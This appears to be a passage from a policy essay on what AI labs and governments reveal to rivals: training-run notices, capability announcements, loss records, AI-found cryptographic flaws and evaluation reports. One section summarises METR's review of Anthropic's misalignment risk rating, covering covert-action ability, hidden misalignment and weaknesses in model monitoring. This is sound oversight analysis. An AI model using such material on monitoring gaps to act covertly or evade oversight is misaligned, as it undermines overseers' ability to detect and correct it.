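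A rival government that reads these forecasts has little reason to relax. If the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days, the rival has hardly any more time to respond, even though six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei says is usually 6 to 12 months at most. Lifland thinks pausing AI research and development altogether would signal seriousness to China. The essay also addresses only the fear that AI is being developed too hastily. Amodei wrote in it that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a Chinese official would notice that too.

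### What outsiders can and cannot check

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that reproduces the announcement's key paragraph, asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the same weeks and chips on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Satellite images could not distinguish the two, because the cooling fans run during both. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, which offers some protection. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could confirm the delay, but a foreign government would have to trust them.

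Even a genuine delay is easy to reverse. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 the company substantially rewrote the policy, arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A foreign analyst who remembers that change would not expect a newly announced delay to last if a competitor posed a serious challenge.

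The announcement also revealed that Anthropic considered its security in November too weak for its next model and expected to improve it by January, which gave thieves a reason to go after the existing models quickly. Competitors learned that the next generation would not be on sale for some months. But the essay also offered an innocent explanation for any sudden tightening of security at Anthropic. This has some value because, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned, a rival might read heavy fortification as a sign of something dangerous.

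### What companies could report before a run

Anthropic chose what to disclose and when, whereas *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers what companies could report routinely. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did so, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, they would share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

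Belfield proposes eight kinds of information. He does not consider rival states as recipients, so this table's entries on how a rival might use the information are additions to his list.

| Information | Who would receive it | What a rival state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | The public, unless commercial harm outweighs the benefit | Time a theft, sabotage or a competing release |
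| Expected compute | The public, with the same condition | Work out how efficient the methods are, once the model is out |
| Description of the training data | The public, with the same condition | Learn which data is worth collecting |
| Expected capability and risk level | The public, with the same condition | Learn what the developer believes is achievable |
| How the company will monitor the run | The public, without details that expose weaknesses | Look for gaps in supervision |
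| Site, owner, energy source and size of the cluster | The public where this is safe, otherwise the home government | Choose a target |
| Security measures | The public learns whether they are adequate, and the home government gets the details | Look for a way in |
| Who will test the model, with what time and resources | The public | Very little |

He argues that advance notice would give governments time to prepare. Until recently they first heard of a powerful model from the company's blog post, which could lead them to overreact. Notice would also let testers reserve staff for the weeks after training. Giving it would take little work, because a company planning an expensive run already has the information.

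The dates, the compute, the amount of data and the expected capability should also fit together, so each helps to check the others. Suppose a state gives notice of a 90-day run using 10²⁷ FLOP. If each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run achieves 40% of that, the number of chips needed is

10²⁷ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 320,000

A rival can compare the number of chips a notice implies with the state's declared total and with the sites it can see. If the state appears to have only 100,000 chips, either the notice is wrong or the state has hidden some. If it has a million, the rival will want to know what the rest are doing. But precise figures also help a rival work out the state's efficiency, as analysts did for DeepSeek's V3. A notice that gave only a range, such as 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would make both estimates less precise.

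### Notice of missile launches

The United States and Russia have long warned each other about missile tests. In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to announce tests that would fly beyond their own territory in the other's direction (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2023). An agreement of 31 May 1988 covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The launching state must give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It sends the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments set up in 1987.

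The agreement's purpose was to reduce "the risk of misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident", according to the White House statement of that day (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators had already drafted nearly identical language for START, a much larger treaty on nuclear weapons, and the Americans proposed taking it out and signing it separately. Both sides could accept giving notice while they were still arguing about how many weapons to keep.

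The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement on ballistic missiles, extends the practice to many more countries and to rockets that launch satellites. According to the text reprinted by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a notice should give the general class of the missile or rocket, a time window for the launch, the launch area and the planned direction. This is vaguer than the 1988 agreement, which requires an area of impact, but that seems sensible because each notice goes to many governments instead of one.

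Advance notice of a missile test reveals little because early-warning satellites and radars would detect the launch within minutes anyway. The notice does not describe the missile's design or accuracy. A rival can use the warning to send ships and aircraft to watch the test, but can do little to a missile that will be in the air for about half an hour. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) counts prior notification among the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk, since more countries and companies now launch rockets and a government could mistake a launch for the start of an attack.

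Advance notice of missile launches has also continued when relations were bad. In 2023 the United States announced that it would stop giving Russia data on the status and location of American missiles. China Daily reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister said his country would still send launch notices under the 1988 agreement, and that Washington intended to do the same. Missile locations help an attacker choose targets, while a launch notice mostly helps prevent a mistake that would be disastrous for both countries.

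The comparison with missile launches is weaker because a training run is harder to detect. A rival can see an unannounced launch and recognize the breach, but an unannounced training run looks like more activity at a data center that was already busy. The absence of a notice therefore doesn't show that no run has started, and a system of notices for AI could not work on trust in the same way unless each side had some other means of detecting large runs. A run also continues for weeks or months, during which a rival can still interfere with it.

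Military exercises are a closer match, since they last for days or weeks and can look like preparations for war. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), Washington and Moscow each year give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers, but they do not have to announce the others. Two AI powers could likewise start by giving notice of only the largest training run each expects to begin that year.

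### Who else can use a date

The dates of a training run are most useful to a saboteur, because an insider or hacker who wants to spoil the run has to be in place before it ends, and data is easiest to poison before the model has trained on it. A thief cares about the end date, when a complete set of weights first exists. Belfield points out that advance notice also helps a government's own cyber agencies defend the run, but a company can tell them privately.

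He also thinks that the location of major runs will become increasingly obvious. In his view, a one-gigawatt cluster is too large to be well suited to serving users, so observers can guess its purpose. Even if he is right, a cluster can work on one run after another, or on many experiments at once. The date of a run is one of the few things a satellite image cannot show, so it becomes more useful to an attacker as outsiders get better at finding the buildings.

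Commercial competitors can also act on a date. Belfield notes that they might change their development and release plans to beat it. Amodei wrote that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that learned of a rival's schedule months in advance could overtake the rival by cutting its own testing short, even if none of the rival's methods leaked. The effect of an announced delay is harder to predict, because a competitor might use the six weeks to take more care or to get ahead.

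### When a run begins and ends

Any rule about advance notice has to define a training run, and developers increasingly train models in ways that make this difficult. After pretraining, a company may post-train the same base model several times, release each version and keep updating it, and none of these steps has to look like the start of a new run. Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, so the company could make its current models considerably more capable before January without breaking its commitment.

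The 14-day wait has the same weakness. It starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides both when training is finished and which models qualify. In his estimates for the longer, 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, so a company that exempted its smaller updates would slow down less than he calculates.

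It would help if a state promised notice whenever the total compute used to train a set of weights, including any earlier model they came from, passed certain thresholds. Suppose it pretrains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and then updates it monthly, using another 10²⁶ each time. No single update would reach a threshold of 10²⁷, but after ten months the updates together would have used as much compute as the original run. If there were a threshold at every multiple of 10²⁷, the state would have to give a second notice at that point. The rule would still miss a model trained on another model's answers, because the compute that produced those answers went into different weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of training. The agreement would need to count compute in a similar way, since a state could evade a limit on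 single runs by dividing one into several.

### Before the run, at its start or after it

Advance notice is the most useful kind of disclosure to a rival that wants to ask questions or object before a run begins, but also to a saboteur, who gets time to prepare. Plans also change. If Anthropic had told foreign governments in October to expect a run in November, it would have had to send a correction, and a suspicious government might have taken the new date for a trick. A state could instead announce a window, as in the Hague Code, by naming only the quarter in which a run will begin. This would leave room for delays and be less helpful to an attacker.

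Notice after completion protects the run but gives no warning. A rival that fears a sudden, decisive advantage would learn of the AI model only when the other state could use it, and in Debs and Monteiro's model that situation is a reason to attack early. Thieves would also learn that finished weights exist. Late notice is still useful for checking earlier statements, especially if the state deposited a sealed record of its plans beforehand and opens it afterwards.

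Between governments, notice at the start of a run is probably the best of the three options. The rival would still have the length of the run, plus the time for post-training and testing, before the model was ready. The notice would come too late for an insider to corrupt the data before training, though hackers could still attack the run in progress. It could give a range for the compute and an approximate duration but leave out the site. It could also go privately to the other government, so that commercial competitors would not see it.

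Advance notice of a training run addresses a rival's fear that a state has secretly begun a run far larger than any before. The rival can check whether the state has enough chips for the run it describes, but not whether the state is hiding a second run. Notice of a commercial run gives up a little time and not much else, because the rival would learn of the run anyway when the product goes on sale, often within months. A model for internal or military use may never go on sale, so without notice the rival might hear of it only from spies. Governments will be least willing to announce these runs, which are the ones rivals most want to know about.

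## Revealing that something works without saying how

If a government announced an internal training run, it would also reveal that it expected the run to be worth the cost. Just knowing that an approach works can help a rival more than technical detail, because the rival no longer has to wonder where to spend its money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that one of eight methods will produce some new ability. It tries five, and all of them fail. The chance that one of the remaining three works has dropped to about 27%, and the next attempt has only a 9% chance, so the director might reasonably close the project. Then a competitor announces that it has the ability. If the competitor used one of the eight methods, the laboratory's next attempt has a one-in-three chance, because the five failures leave only three candidates, even though the announcement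 didn't reveal which method worked.

News that something works helps a laboratory a lot if it would otherwise have given up, as Smyth recognised when he called Hiroshima "the great disclosure". It is less help to a laboratory that was already committed, though it may lead that laboratory to work faster. The news also helps more if it rules out some of the methods a laboratory is still considering.

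### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per problem, the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to teach o1 to reason productively. It also published two graphs with no numbers on the compute axes. In one, accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and in the other it rose as the model spent longer on each problem. OpenAI did not explain how it graded attempts, which problems it trained on, or whether the model searched through alternative lines of reasoning. It hid the raw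 reasoning from customers, partly for competitive advantage, but it published a few complete examples, and customers could see how much the model wrote because OpenAI charged them for the hidden text.

The graphs probably helped competitors more than the scores did, because a steadily rising line suggests that more spending will keep improving results, while a high score shows only that something worked once.

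DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. The finished model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025 with downloadable weights and a paper describing the method. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1, but scored lower than o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 71.5% against 75.7%.

The method was simpler than many people had guessed. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, mostly using simple rules to check whether the final answer was right. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also reported failed attempts to train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning and to use a tree search like AlphaGo's. Both methods were popular guesses about how o1 worked, so competitors relying on OpenAI's hints could easily have pursued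 the wrong one.

The timing supports the view that the announcement helped. Alibaba, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also released reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. In its paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of reasoning, and uses o1 as the standard to match.

But DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The press had reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project as early as November 2023. After R1 came out, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Ten weeks is also a short time to do such a project from scratch.

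Anthropic's record suggests that knowing an approach works is not enough to reproduce it quickly. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 for models without that kind of reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025, a year after the approach was widely known to work. He suspects this was the same speedup arriving late, but others credit AI coding agents, and the data are sparse.

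Most likely, DeepSeek already had the technique and o1 gave the company a reason to spend more on it. Nobody can know what DeepSeek would have done without o1.

DeepSeek published its method for training R1, and within days of the model's release a small group at Berkeley reproduced the core result in a simple arithmetic game for about $30. OpenAI's announcement was useful to companies that could afford months of failed experiments, but DeepSeek's paper also helped people without that kind of money.

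### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, including an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like", and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its loss would be

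(0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) / 3 ≈ 1.03

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability is about 50%.

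Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for METR that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

A rival can use the loss figures OpenAI shared to work out where its progress came from. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The chain-of-thought reasoning that made o1 successful does not lower the loss, so this improvement must have come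 from pretraining, which had received less attention than reinforcement learning.

A competitor would still have to search widely, because OpenAI could have used more compute, better data, a better design or some combination of these, and each category contains hundreds of possible changes. Knowing each model's training compute would narrow the search, but the record does not include it. An attentive competitor may also have known much of this already, since OpenAI's president had publicly mentioned the two years of research that gw credits for the jump.

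A rival cannot easily place its own models on OpenAI's scale either. It does not have the test code, and its tokenizer may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of 30%. The loss is 1.20 for a model that treats the word as one token, but averages 0.60 per token for a model that splits it into two. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss would look misleadingly low. Measuring loss per character would mostly fix this.

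Even OpenAI's own curve has problems. The company switched tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the earlier figures may not account for the change. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Pachocki published the record to win support for "common limits", under which developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. He thought this mattered more than the help he was giving competitors. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return, so the disclosure brought some openness from a competitor, though Anthropic had also been calling for the industry to pace itself.

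The measure would reassure a foreign government less, because a stable loss does not mean stable abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. A state could also cheat, and a rival shown only the loss could not tell. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities that matter.

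### HAWK and the weaknesses nobody has named

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers. The forum post *AI, Crypto, and Quantum Computers* (2026) notes that HAWK's security depended on the lattice isomorphism problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the problem is to find how one lattice can be rotated onto another. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. A scheme meant to withstand about 2¹²⁸ steps would withstand only about 2⁶⁴. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

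Anthropic could publish the whole method at little risk because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. That price was probably more useful to a rival than the attack, because any government with a comparable model now knew that trying it on other cryptography was likely to be worthwhile. In late November Anthropic also announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical problems behind the newest encryption. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) took this seriously in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* but saw no immediate threat.

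The companies were more secretive about weaknesses in cryptography in current use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of it. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA called the same discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

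The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the request came before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. By 8 December the agency was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

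Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Withholding the dates makes sense because a rival that knew them could estimate which generation of models could do the work and how soon its own models could.

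The companies did not name an algorithm, but their statements narrowed the possibilities. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which excludes programming errors. They also said that the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected, and that the findings had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers. They urged everyone to move to the new standards, which replace today's public-key cryptography. Most of today's methods rely on the difficulty of either factoring large numbers or computing discrete logarithms, with the elliptic-curve methods that protect Bitcoin relying on the latter. A reader could reasonably conclude that the weaknesses concern at least one of these problems.

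Most of these clues were hard to avoid. Banks have to know that their encryption needs replacing and that the replacement is safe, and nobody can tell them this publicly without also telling foreign intelligence services.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, opposes slowing the research but favours careful disclosure. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers strengthen cryptography by attacking it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had already suggested in September that AI might break the shaky mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption, so foreign researchers did not need the NSA to give them the idea.

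Her argument is persuasive about research but does not settle what to announce. Delaying a rival is valuable while defenders are replacing their systems, even if the rival would eventually find the same weaknesses. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs six to twelve months to match the models involved, which is Amodei's estimate of the usual American lead. It could then find the weaknesses between June and December 2027, counting from December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will surely take longer. If the announcement persuades a rival to start looking now instead of next summer, defenders lose some of the time it was meant to give them. Saying nothing would probably have been worse, since few organisations would hurry an expensive replacement without knowing why.

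### How narrow a search is left

| Announcement | What it encouraged rivals to pursue | What they still had to find |
|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning | How to grade attempts, which problems to use, and whether to add a search |
| HAWK, July 2026 | AI attacks on other cryptography | Nothing about HAWK, but everything about the next target |
| Loss record, November 2026 | Better pretraining | Whether compute, data or design made the difference, and which changes |
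| Joint statement, December 2026 | Weaknesses in today's public-key cryptography | Which scheme, and the flaw itself |

OpenAI's loss record narrows competitors' search the least of the four, since every laboratory was already trying to improve pretraining. It may still have led laboratories to move money from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The o1 announcement was much more specific because it named the technique and the resource to increase, leaving choices that a competent team could test within months.

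The December statement narrows the subject even further, perhaps to two mathematical problems, but each attempt is harder to judge. A team training a reasoning model can use test scores to spot a bad idea early, while a team looking for a flaw in factoring may see no sign of progress until it succeeds. Mathematicians have worked on factoring for decades, and people tend to give up on such searches, so the certainty that a flaw exists is especially valuable. AI also makes it easier to keep trying, as the HAWK attack showed.

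### What a government could announce

Announcing a success rarely reassures a rival and often increases its fear. The December statement could lead Beijing to think that the NSA can read Chinese messages, or soon will. OpenAI's loss record is a little more reassuring because it includes the internal model, so competitors can see roughly how far its pretraining is ahead of the products on sale and need not imagine something worse.

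Whether rivals can check a claim that something works depends on what the owner releases with it. Anyone with an account could give o1 a new mathematics problem, and cryptographers could work through the attack on HAWK. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's loss measurements without the test code, or confirm a weakness that nobody has described. A government could prove that it had a powerful factoring method by publishing the factors of a large number that no one else could factor. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, without learning how the government found them. But this proof would frighten rivals far more than a vague statement would.

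A rival that hears an approach works can accelerate its own program by redirecting its budget the same week. Its leaders don't need stolen documents to tell a research director to triple spending on reinforcement learning.

A rival would have learned about o1 as soon as OpenAI sold it, so only an announcement well before the release would have revealed anything. An internal success stays secret longer, though perhaps not by much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartmentalization, which limits how many people know a whole technique, as the central principle of protecting insights. However, an engineer who understands only one part may still know that the whole technique works, and could tell someone so in a short conversation. Rumours preceded both o1 and the joint statement.

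A government that wants to acknowledge a success should describe the result and leave out the approach. If it announces that its model solves three-quarters of a set of problems, rivals learn that the goal is achievable. Adding that accuracy keeps rising with more reinforcement learning also shows them where to invest, without making the program look less threatening.

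## Evaluation results: scores, thresholds and redacted reports

A claim that a model solves three-quarters of a set of problems is an evaluation result. A government could also release results from tests for dangerous abilities, which are the ones a rival worries about. Suppose a laboratory tests whether its newest model can break into computer networks, and the model gets into 31 of 50 practice networks. The government could publish the raw score, 62%, or say only that the model stayed below a danger threshold of 80%, fixed beforehand. It could also describe the test method, such as how many attempts the model had and what tools it could use, or share the test questions, in this case the practice networks.

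| Release | Which fear does it answer? | Can the rival check it? | What could the rival do with it? | Would the rival learn it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The model is far ahead of what the rival expects | Only by running the same model | Measure the gap between the two programs | Roughly, once the model is on sale |
| Threshold statement | The model can already do one particular dangerous thing | Only by running the same model | Little, until the answer changes | Perhaps not until someone uses the ability |
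| Test method | The developer tested carelessly | It can judge the method, but not whether the developer followed it | Copy techniques that get more out of a model | In part, because many testers publish theirs |
| Test questions | The test was too easy | Yes, by trying them on its own models | Train on them | Rarely, if the tester guards them |

The test questions give away the most. A rival that received all 50 practice networks could use them to train a model to hack better. Software can confirm a break-in automatically, so the networks would suit the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A detailed description of the method can also give a rival capability, because the software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry after a failure works just as well outside the test.

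Raw scores matter most for models that nobody outside the developer can use. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included some scores for the unreleased Model 2. A foreign government had no other lawful way to get those scores.

### How close "below the threshold" can be

A threshold statement reveals little because it omits the distance to the threshold, which a rival would want to know when deciding whether to worry. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Someone who read only that sentence could have imagined a speedup of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished text METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true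 figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a foreign official who thought the threshold marked the point where danger begins would find them alarming together.

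Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated two of them, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing the August verdicts with February's has to check whether the models or the definitions changed.

### METR's review of the August risk report

The first threat in Anthropic's report is misalignment in high-stakes settings. The Next Web reported that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low, up from very low in February. METR published its assessment of that rating on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

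The three reviewers read the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. They had no other evidence from inside the company, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After the company commented, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

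METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR could agree with the rating and still reject much of the case for it because Anthropic had made several arguments, any one of which, if strong enough, would mean the risk was low. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. METR relied mainly on the first claim. It thought the models were safe mostly because they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of their training or safeguards.

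After reading the withheld examples, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested. This bias is hard to avoid even when nobody means to mislead, because an example of failed monitoring shows attackers how to get past it. A company therefore has a good security reason to remove such examples, but doing so also removes the evidence that would most lower a reader's opinion of the monitoring. Foreign readers should expect the public version of any such report to be too favourable about security, by an amount they cannot estimate.

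That reader can at least learn from METR's review which way the missing evidence points. A spy can also learn from it that the monitoring has weaknesses, though not where they are. That seems a minor loss, because a competent intelligence service would have tested the monitoring anyway.

The reason for the low risk rating matters more to a rival than the rating itself. If a model is safe because its developer can control it, the next model may be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much harm, the rating no longer applies once a more capable model arrives. A rating based on limited capability could reassure a government in Beijing a little about the models of July 2026 if it feared an American laboratory might lose control of its AI, but would give it no reason to worry less about those of 2027.

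### More access, more redaction

The October review has an obvious limitation for a sceptical foreigner because Anthropic could have vetoed it. The company allowed this critical review to appear, but readers can't see any reviews that a company has blocked. Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team and could publish their risk analysis without a company veto, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news article.

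Assessors with better access may still be unable to publish much of what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found the rough doubling in pace described earlier, drew on extensive internal data. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The October reviewers lost nothing to redaction, but they had seen little compared with METR's assessors in November.

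A reader of the November assessment therefore can't check METR's argument and has to trust METR. That may be enough for an American legislator. A Chinese official would have to trust a Berkeley nonprofit that works inside an American company with the company's permission. The official would also have to trust METR's judgement, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

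METR reduces the problem by stating whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted parts. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets and helps readers judge how far to rely on the argument. Governments could ask their own reviewers to do the same.

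### Executive Order 14409 and secret tests

The American government has chosen to keep its own tests of AI models' hacking abilities secret. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

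Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom they can help choose. This limited release may come well before the public one. The order says that none of this authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

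The order does not require anyone to publish a score, the threshold or the names of covered models. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticised the order's lack of openness but thought few people would object to its cybersecurity measures in isolation.

The order does not explain the secrecy, but the reasons are easy to guess. If the questions became public, developers might train on them, even by accident, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of what the models can do. A realistic hacking test may also contain real weaknesses. If the NSA tested models on a flaw in a foreign router that it was exploiting itself, publishing the test would let the owner fix the router. The threshold is sensitive too, because it might show how strong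 an attack the government thinks American networks can survive.

To a rival, though, secret tests run by the NSA may look like preparations for an attack, because the agency breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to coordinate on assessing how models might serve both defensive and offensive operations. The order subjects the government's access to rules on confidentiality and use, but a foreign government can't read those rules. It learns that the United States has set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and that American spies may get such models before hospitals and banks do.

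The government could reduce this suspicion with little downside by publishing the rules on use. It could also release old test questions once the owners of the affected software have fixed the flaws, so that outsiders could judge how hard the tests were.

### Why a reassuring result may be wrong

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best it can do, and weak elicitation produces a low score for a capable model. Suppose a model breaks into a given network in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually report failure. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, succeeds with probability

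1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Outside testers rarely have the time to be that thorough. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days to run a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A government that had stolen the weights could spend months testing the same model.

A foreign government that tests an American product as a customer has a further handicap, because the product's safeguards may block the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The public version can therefore score much lower than the underlying model would.

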